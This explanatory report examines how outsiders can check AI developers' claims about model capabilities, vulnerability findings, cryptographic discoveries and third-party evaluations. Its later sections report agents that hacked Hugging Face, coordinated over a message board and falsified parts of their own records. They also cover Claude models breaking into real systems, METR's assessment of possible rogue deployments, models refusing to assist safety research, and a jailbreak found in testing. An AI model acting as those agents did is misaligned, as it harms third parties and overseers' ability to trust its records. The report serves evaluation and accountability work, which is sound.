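| Uses a better fallback model | 40% | 60 | 72 |
| Narrows the filter | 10% | 50 | 77 |

A researcher who repeats the test and gets 77 might conclude that the model has improved a lot, even though the developer has only adjusted a filter. Anthropic made both kinds of change to Fable 5's biology safeguards during the summer.

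Some developers let customers request a fixed version of a model. This keeps the weights the same, but a test may still give different results if the developer changes the filters around the model. Once the developer retires the version, outsiders can't run the test again. The original result may still be right, but other researchers have to trust whoever reported it, much as they would have to trust the developer.

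Researchers can reduce the problem by saving every prompt and answer, along with the date, the settings and any notice of fallback. They can also run a fixed set of harmless control questions at the same time. If the control answers change later, the product has probably changed.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) argues for this kind of regular monitoring. It cites earlier research showing that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months, including in accuracy and safety behaviour.

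### Hidden reasoning, account bans and cost

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but users often see only a summary or nothing. For a researcher studying deception, the missing text may be the most useful part. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's reasoning is denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. A user who sees only a summary couldn't check this, because the summary might be clear even if the original was not.

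Lambert suspects that reasoning text is unusually valuable for training rival models, which would give developers a commercial reason to hide it. Hiding it also weakens other checks. For example, Chauvin and colleagues could not monitor two endpoints because the provider hid the reasoning, including the first word the model produced. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to use the reasoning summaries that users do get to check which model is answering.

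Developers' terms of use are another obstacle, because researchers who probe for dangerous behaviour risk losing their accounts. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that few of the six developers they studied had an adequate appeals process. A banned researcher can lose access halfway through a study, and others may avoid the subject.

Cost limits what researchers can repeat. Chauvin and colleagues mention an earlier project, DailyBench, that ran standard tests on five APIs but stopped after 40 days because of the expense. Testing agents costs far more than asking short questions. If each of 10,000 tasks used 100,000 tokens of output, the output alone would cost $50,000 at Fable's launch price.

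### Safe harbours and researcher access

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who follow certain rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. Harrington and Vermeulen judged that existing promises might not stop legal risk from discouraging research. They recommended that developers adopt comprehensive safe harbours and give researchers a fast way to appeal account bans. Researchers need both because a promise not to sue them doesn't restore a closed account.

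Developers reasonably worry that malicious users will claim to be researchers. A safe harbour could address this by protecting only people who follow agreed methods and don't spread dangerous material. Someone would still have to judge the difficult cases, and a developer would have a conflict of interest when judging research that embarrasses it.

Harrington and Vermeulen therefore proposed that an independent body manage researchers' access. They also wanted cheaper access, clearer version records and the chance to study models without their usual filters, which would provide the missing number in the mixed-score formula. They thought the more ambitious changes would probably need government action. Developers seem least likely to accept an independent access programme voluntarily, since they would give up control over who studies their products.

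The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. Harrington and Vermeulen thought it could also cover AI products built into those platforms, and two research groups had used it to ask Microsoft for data about public use of its Copilot assistant. Such data would show how people use a product, but it wouldn't let researchers test the model behind it.

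Users could also pool their records, as Harrington and Vermeulen suggested. If several thousand Fable users reported how many of their sessions involved fallback, researchers could estimate the rate without relying on Anthropic. The sample might be biased, since people who often trigger the filters have more reason to take part. Even so, a pooled rate of 20 percent would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the average was below 5 percent.

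### Models that anyone can download

Many of these obstacles disappear when a developer publishes the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and made the weights public on 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The company said this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

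Anyone with enough computing power can check the 81 percent if the test is also public. They can use the same weights next year, even if Moonshot has replaced the model. Nobody can secretly add a filter or close their account, and they can read all the reasoning text.

They can also train the model on hacking material and see how quickly it regains the skill. This would show whether Moonshot's precaution offers lasting protection, although an attacker could use the same training to restore the skill for misuse.

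The 90.5 percent figure is harder to check because it appears to describe a version trained with the cyberattack material left in. Outsiders would need that version as well as the public one, and they would need the training data to confirm what Moonshot removed. The public weights let people verify what the model can do now, but not Moonshot's account of how it was trained.

Repeating a test on the same weights doesn't guarantee identical answers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of the same models, with randomness turned off, and the outputs never matched exactly. Differences in hardware and software were probably responsible, so testers should compare average results over many questions.

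Kimi K3.1 Pro is also too large for most people to run, so many will use it through a hosting company. They will have to trust that company unless someone checks its service against the public weights. Mei and colleagues' method could do this with a few hundred requests, but the tester needs the hardware to run the original model. If the host adds its own filters, tests of the downloaded weights may not reflect what its customers get.

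## Claims about models the public cannot use

Outsiders can't test a model that its developer keeps to itself, but they can sometimes check what it has produced. Anyone can check a mathematical proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. Outsiders can check a software flaw once its details are public. If the developer keeps a finding secret, only the people it has briefed can check it.

| What the model found | Who can check it | What outsiders still take on trust |
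|---|---|---|
| A proof, published with a version that computers can check | Anyone | How the model found it |
| Software flaws that still need fixing | The software's makers and hired reviewers now, everyone after publication | How many other reports were wrong |
| Weaknesses in cryptography that people still use | Governments that the developers or their allies have briefed | Almost everything |

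### A proof from an unreleased model

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem concerns operators, rules that move the points of a space in a linear way. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every operator on complex numbers maps some line into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the kind of infinite-dimensional space that matters most in physics, maps some closed subspace other than the zero point and the whole space into itself. Anthropic's model constructed an operator that doesn't.

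According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), the five-page paper's closing note credits the proof to an internal research model, which found it on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and worked with the model to improve the writing.

Anthropic also released a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The computer accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from earlier ones, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one in the paper. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed.

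Outsiders confirmed within days that the proof matched the claim, and they did not need access to the model to do so. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from Anthropic's source files and ran it through three separate checkers, which all accepted it. The site also traced every definition to make sure the theorem was about Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians had already found counterexamples in more general spaces in the 1980s. As a control, it removed the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes the theorem false, and the proof stopped working.

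The result is therefore as well verified as a claim about an AI system's work can be, but the evidence about the model is much thinner. The proof would be just as valid if a person had written it, and a checker can't tell from it whether one did, how much people steered the work, or what the computing cost. A model that solves one in ten of the famous problems it tries could produce the same five-page proof as a model that solves one in ten thousand.

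According to the paper's brief account, on 5 November, while working on the problem, the model read a construction from an OpenAI result on a related question, and its proof builds on that idea. Readers have only Anthropic's word for the dates and for the division of labour.

Anthropic has previously released more about how a model did its work. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of an eleven-day project in August, with verbatim excerpts from the model's reasoning. Both help readers follow the work, but Anthropic chose the excerpts. A complete log of attempts, costs and human messages would be much better evidence, though an outsider would still have to confirm that the log was complete, as with the tests in a system card.

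### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

Software flaws take longer to check. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by its researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. It said the model had also turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 working attacks, compared with two for the company's previous best model. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its severity rating in 89 percent of them.

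Anthropic withheld most of the details. By convention, security researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a fix if one arrives sooner, so that users have time to update.

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

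Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities there and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The update gives a fuller account of what happened to these:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity reports |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Reviewed, mostly by six outside security firms | 1,752 |
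| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Sent to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The last two rows include some reports that Anthropic sent at maintainers' request without a full review.

### False alarms and selected examples

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (April 2026), Schneier and Lie objected that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but wanted to know how often its model flagged code that had no bugs. Other researchers had found that AI systems that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code.

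Suppose a model scans 1,000 files, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and finds nine of the ten. If it also flags 5 percent of the 990 sound files, it produces about 50 false alarms, and only about 15 percent of its reports are correct. Someone who saw only the nine successes could not tell how many of the model's reports were false.

Anthropic answered part of the objection with its May figures. Of the 1,752 reports that people had reviewed, 90.6 percent were real. But Anthropic didn't explain how it chose those reports, and another 4,450 rated high or critical were still unreviewed. If only half of the unreviewed reports were real, the share of real reports across both groups would be about 61 percent.

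The model's severity ratings also looked less accurate than in April. Reviewers confirmed only 69 percent of the real flaws as high or critical. This measure differs slightly from the earlier 89 percent agreement, but the result suggests that the first 198 cases may have overstated the ratings' accuracy.

Schneier and Lie also doubted that success on browsers and popular open-source projects would carry over to medical devices, industrial controls or regional banking software, which probably appear less often in the model's training data. They wanted access for specialists in those fields, independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures.

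The security blog flyingpenguin was much more hostile. Its post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complains that the model's 244-page system card has no list of vulnerabilities, breakdown by severity or false-alarm rate. In June, the blog's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) added that Anthropic had published no steps for reproducing its showcase findings, and advised companies not to pay extra for Mythos until someone independent had verified the claims.

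The blog's complaint about reproduction is fair, at least for flaws that already had a fix, but some of its other arguments are weaker. It compares 75 fixes with 23,019 findings, but maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. A better comparison is with the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Maintainers had fixed about 14 percent of those, with much of the 90-day period still left.

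The blog also argues that the official security advisories show about three vulnerabilities, compared with Mozilla's count of 271. Both numbers could be right, because a software maker can group many bugs under one advisory entry. Outsiders therefore can't check Mozilla's count just by adding up advisory entries.

### Can public models find the same bugs?

Several teams tried to reproduce the showcase findings with public models. Schneier and Lie say the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models. According to flyingpenguin, all eight of the open-weight models that Aisle tested detected a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had featured. Niels Provos, the engineer who introduced the OpenBSD flaw in 1998, used public models to find it again, along with some new flaws.

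These experiments are good evidence that the featured bugs are real, because people found them without Mythos. But they also make it harder for Anthropic to argue that finding such bugs takes a model too dangerous to release. Anthropic itself defended Fable 5 on similar grounds in June, by showing that weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

A flaw is easier to find when you already know roughly where it is. A fair comparison would give Mythos and a public model the same large body of code, with no hints, and count both the real flaws and the false alarms. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Anthropic's most striking comparison, 181 working attacks against two, measured how well models exploit flaws, while most of the replications tested whether models could find them. In at least one exception, a firm called Calif.io used Opus 4.6 to reproduce the FreeBSD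 exploit in about four hours.

In the FreeBSD case, another organisation had fixed the same code in 2007, but FreeBSD never adopted the fix. flyingpenguin argues that the fix was in Mythos's training data, so the model may have reproduced the flaw from that data instead of discovering it. Outsiders can't settle this without access to the training data. The answer makes little difference to people running FreeBSD, because the flaw was there either way.

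Outsiders can now test some of this, because the public Fable 5.1 has let users search source code for vulnerabilities since September. A researcher could run it on code with known flaws and measure the false-alarm rate, which nobody outside the programme could do for Mythos Preview in April. Because Fable 5.1 is a later model with filters, the result would only roughly indicate how good Mythos Preview was.

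### What had become public by November

Much of the later evidence comes from a public ledger of vulnerabilities that Anthropic started on 22 May. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the company didn't update it until early September. By then Anthropic counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger and 202 had fixes.

Garrity repeated the exercise for his employer, the security company VulnCheck, on 9 November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the total at 37,966 findings, with 7,349 made public and 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months and recorded 15 more fixes. It had also marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419.

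The low number of fixes was easy to excuse in May, when the reports were new, but is harder to excuse six months later. Even so, an unfixed flaw can be real. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time. Anthropic also notes on its disclosure dashboard that some maintainers ship fixes without announcing them, so the true number is probably higher.

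By Anthropic's own count, the share of reviewed reports that were real had risen to 94.2 percent, though VulnCheck questions how the company counts duplicates and withdrawn findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Those reports came from a scanner that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so they don't directly contradict the figure for reviewed reports, but they do suggest that the human review makes the reports much more accurate.

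Other evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's own counts. For *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*, Dudley and Burke (2026) obtained internal Microsoft documents showing that Mythos had flagged hundreds of bugs, many of them critical, in more than a dozen products. Microsoft's engineers were struggling to fix them fast enough. Staff wrote the documents to manage a problem and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

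Public vulnerability data support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 vulnerabilities to Anthropic by November, about 0.5 percent of all those published in 2026. Companies don't always say which tool found a flaw, which may explain part of the difference. Other AI models, or companies looking harder after the April announcement, could also have contributed to the June rise.

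The evidence supports the claim that Mythos finds many serious flaws in important software. It is weaker on how much better Mythos is than publicly available rivals, and the total of more than 10,000 flaws still depends mostly on reports from Anthropic and its partners.

### Proving that a finding existed

A developer can use a cryptographic commitment to prove that it had a finding on a certain date without revealing the finding. The commitment depends on a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or find another document that matches it.

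1. The developer writes a report, m, that describes the flaw, and picks a long random number, r.
2. It calculates the hash c = H(r, m) and publishes only c.
3. Once users have had time to update their software, it publishes r and m.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash of r and m. If it equals c, the developer had exactly this report when it published c.

The random number stops people from guessing. Without it, someone who suspected a particular flaw could hash likely descriptions until one matched.

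Anthropic uses commitments in its ledger. Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have exploited it to set up a convincing fake bank website. If Anthropic publishes a commitment to its report of such a flaw before the fix, readers can later confirm that it didn't write the report after seeing the fix.

The commitment doesn't prove that the flaw is real or that an AI model found it. Readers have to examine the code to confirm the flaw, and they have only Anthropic's word that a model found it. The developer also has to publish a commitment promptly, because it can't prove that a report existed before the commitment was published. Any new hashes in the batch of findings Anthropic added in September could prove only that the reports existed by September.

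Commitments could also help with false alarms. If a developer published a commitment to each report before anyone reviewed it, readers would know how many reports there were and how many the developer never revealed. Anthropic's ledger covers only findings that the company has reported to maintainers or plans to report, so a false alarm that reviewers catch early may never appear there.

### Weaknesses that only governments have seen

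On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose.

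The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect new US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The public can't test either assurance or check that the two companies made their discoveries separately.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre provided some confirmation. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists at a briefing on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, that it concerned algorithms in use, and that there was no immediate threat. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

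This confirmation matters because the British agency has expert cryptographers and no AI model to sell. But it learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and it is unclear whether British experts worked through the mathematics themselves. The agency also belongs to GCHQ, which intercepts communications as well as protecting them, as does the NSA. In principle, both might have reasons to keep a weakness secret for longer than defenders need.

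Governments have confirmed secret findings before. In June, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported flaws found during testing of Mythos. The public may never be able to check those flaws.

Anthropic has handled other cryptographic findings more openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an improved attack that Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The company also showed results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new quantum-resistant standards, to a group of outside cryptographers on 16 November before publishing them two weeks later.

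CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), released the day the findings were published, concludes that the new attack was far from practical. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer. Other experts could read the papers and disagree, but people who were not briefed cannot do the same for the weaknesses mentioned in the December statement.

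CIRG also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent. This would help fill in the missing failure rate, both for cryptography and for the invariant subspace proof. But if the companies listed every major system that had resisted their models, readers could work out which ones had not, and therefore which systems had secret weaknesses.

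Each company could have avoided that problem by publishing a hash of its findings on 5 December and revealing the text later. Readers could then have checked that both companies had their findings by that date and whether they had found the same weakness. The statement mentions no such commitment. A commitment wouldn't have helped anyone judge the danger now, but it would have taken almost no effort.

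Outsiders can at least watch what the companies do. Both promised to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Part of this promise is easy to check, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see which kind of encryption it uses. Outsiders cannot see the companies' internal systems this way.

### Marketing or caution?

A model that is too dangerous to sell is good advertising for the company that built it. The blog flyingpenguin points out that Anthropic charged partners about five times as much for Mythos as for its public Opus model and filed to go public on 1 June. Google, Nvidia and Cisco were trying the model and also owned stakes in Anthropic. The blog argues that this arrangement is circular because the companies that vouch for Mythos profit if people believe them.

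The timing of later announcements could raise the same suspicion. A photograph in the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) shows Anthropic executives at the Nasdaq on 19 November for the company's stock-market listing. According to Novaknown, Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis became public the next day. The timing may have been good marketing, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, which anyone can verify by running the checkers. Motives matter much more for the claims about secret cryptographic weaknesses, because the public has little other evidence by which to judge them.

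There is also a strong case for secrecy. Even Microsoft couldn't fix the flaws in its software as fast as Mythos found them, and a full list would have been very useful to criminals. Anthropic also put Fable 5 on general sale about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, which suggests that scarcity wasn't its only aim.

Both motives could easily be at work, and outsiders can't measure either. They can more usefully ask whether each withheld fact would help an attacker. The location of an unfixed flaw obviously would, but the false-alarm rate, the cost per finding and the number of failed attempts mostly wouldn't, so safety is a poor reason to withhold them. Anthropic published some figures of this kind in May, after critics had asked for them.

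Cryptography is a harder case, because even the name of a weak algorithm would tell attackers where to look. A software maker can often fix a bug in weeks, but replacing an algorithm across the internet takes years. Software flaws are customarily kept secret for no more than 90 days, but Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publishing their methods. Britain's deadline for moving its highest-priority systems to the new standards is the end of 2030. If the companies wait until then, the public will have to take their word and their governments' for four years.

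## Outside evaluators with special access

A few outside organisations get to test models that the public can't use. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their agents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly pursue aims of their own. These evaluators have more access than any customer, but usually only because a developer has agreed to give it.

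### What evaluators receive

| What the developer provides | Claim it helps to test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of the model | The model is safe enough to release | The released version may differ |
| A version that doesn't refuse requests | The model lacks a dangerous ability | The public gets a different configuration |
| A switch to turn filters on and off | The filters stop dangerous answers | Attackers may find methods that the evaluator didn't try |
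| The model's full reasoning text | The model did its best and wasn't being deceptive | The text may leave out what drove the answer |
| Internal documents and test results | The system card matches the company's own records | Some records may be missing |
| Staff interviews | Staff follow the written procedures | Staff may not know, or may not say |

An evaluator can check a claim that a model can't give much help with biological weapons by questioning a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse. If the answers are poor, the reasoning text may show whether the model lacked the ability or withheld help. The evaluator can then compare these findings with the developer's own test results.

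Developers sometimes give an evaluator a statement about their internal results instead of the results themselves. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The assurance was useful because OpenAI could have been embarrassed later if it was false, but METR still had to take it on trust.

Some evaluators can also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which helps a lot in studying rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A tester with the probabilities can estimate the chance of that answer directly.

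Evaluators need time to use this access. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators got only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer evaluation can delay the launch, though, and if the developer keeps training the model in the meantime, the evaluators may test a model quite different from the one released.

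The Code requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that means, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- **Level 1** allows the evaluator to query the model and gives basic information about it. This might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **Level 2** adds a partial view of the model's internal values, the ability to train it on the evaluator's own data, and details of the developer's tests and safeguards. It might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
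- **Level 3** opens up the whole model, along with full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. It might suit a very large jump in ability, or a launch that depends on the evaluators' results.

The scale is sensible, but someone, usually the developer, has to decide how big the jump is before the evaluators start work. An evaluator who gets Level 1 access to a supposedly minor update may never discover that the update needed Level 3 access.

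### The UK's tests of Mythos and GPT-5.5

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that AISI tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025. AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview, which only Anthropic's partners could use, gave the public some of the first outside evidence about the model.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier frontier models. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level challenges in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was also the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders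 or security monitoring, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-protected company.

In May, AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The increase from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in more than a third of such comparisons. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

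These tests helped with a question that couldn't be answered from Project Glasswing's bug counts, because AISI could compare Mythos with a rival on the same tasks. AISI could also compare both models with its earlier estimates of how fast AI hacking abilities were improving. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though AISI couldn't tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

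AISI also tests whether models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as coding assistants. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by four models. However, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and the finished Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part in the research. Refusals hinder the evaluation as well as the research, because evaluators can't tell whether a model that refuses the work would have done it honestly. AISI later ran an expanded set of these tests on pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

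AISI had less time with Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed at launch that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. AISI also reported a security incident during its testing of the model, and Anthropic says it plans to examine the records of what the model did.

### METR's work inside the companies

SB 53 does not require developers to publish reports on models that only their own staff use. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' full reasoning text. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

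METR examined whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security measures. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

METR tested the agents' abilities itself, but it relied on the companies for much of its information about their internal practices. It had better evidence about Anthropic's monitoring because it had helped test that monitoring from inside the company in a separate exercise.

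METR also reviews some of the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models. To review a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and other material. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that evaluators don't have when they test a model before release.

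METR was more critical of the section of Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models would automate AI research. Its original review found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then prepared changes, which METR considered in a second review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a staff survey and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report.

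The most intensive case followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. They found that hundreds of agents had used a shared message board to coordinate the attack and that some had falsified small parts of their own records.

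OpenAI originally planned to give the investigators two days of access. It invited them back when they questioned how it had put the data together, and again when they noted that the data was incomplete. This illustrates why access needs to last long enough for investigators to check the data again. Even after the return visits, a small fraction of the agents' activity was missing, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

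OpenAI also set the scope, excluding related incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's investigation. OpenAI released its own 37-page account of the whole episode on the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). METR hadn't seen that account before publication and did not check its claims.

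To find the cause of an incident like the Hugging Face one, independent investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to METR, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour went away, though this could be very expensive for a frontier model.

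METR is also due to review four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models believed they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automated scan flagged, and found no others as serious. It would be useful for an outside reviewer to check a sample of the records that the scan did not flag. In early December, METR's home page did not list a finished review, though it did list a separate assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October.

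### Who chooses, pays and approves

A developer usually decides whether an evaluation happens. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, although similar US organisations got it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern within the British government.

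The explanation may be innocent, since Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations at the time and was negotiating with the US government to admit others. But the case shows how easily a voluntary arrangement can end. An evaluator that published an embarrassing result could lose access to the next model, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the result was the reason.

Financial conflicts of interest are easier to deal with. METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It accepts free use of the companies' models, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation alone, because much of this testing would be hard to afford otherwise. AISI is one of METR's funders, and METR has a small contract with the EU's AI Office, so these bodies aren't entirely independent of one another. Apollo Research bars anyone with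 a financial interest in a company from working on evaluations of it.

Companies have had more influence over publication. METR used to need their approval to publish some of its reports. It kept the right to publish the Frontier Risk Report without approval, which was a clear improvement, but each company could redact its own confidential information. Each could also withdraw without public notice before approving the use of that information. If one had withdrawn, the public would have seen a report on three companies and had no reason to ask about a fourth.

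OpenAI could redact any confidential information from the Hugging Face report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR now opens such reports with a short statement on whether the company removed anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers still can't check the missing material themselves, but they can rely on the word of an evaluator who doesn't work for the developer.

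METR, unusually, acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and there's no sign that a company dictated them, but such reports are likely to be somewhat gentler than the evidence warrants.

Confidentiality can hide the existence of an evaluation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This is a reasonable way to prevent leaks, but it also means outsiders can't count the evaluations that never led to a published report, so they can't tell whether the published ones are typical.

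### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit should state how much confidence it can justify. Their scale has four levels:

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take great skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
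| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, unredacted safety documents and interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
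| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Several independent audit teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the computer hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor trusts the company. At Level 1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says about itself. At Level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, which can catch a developer that published only its best results. The auditor also checks that the tested model is the one customers are using. Level 3 is meant to catch most deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues designed Level 4 for situations such as an arms-control treaty, where each side assumes the other may cheat.

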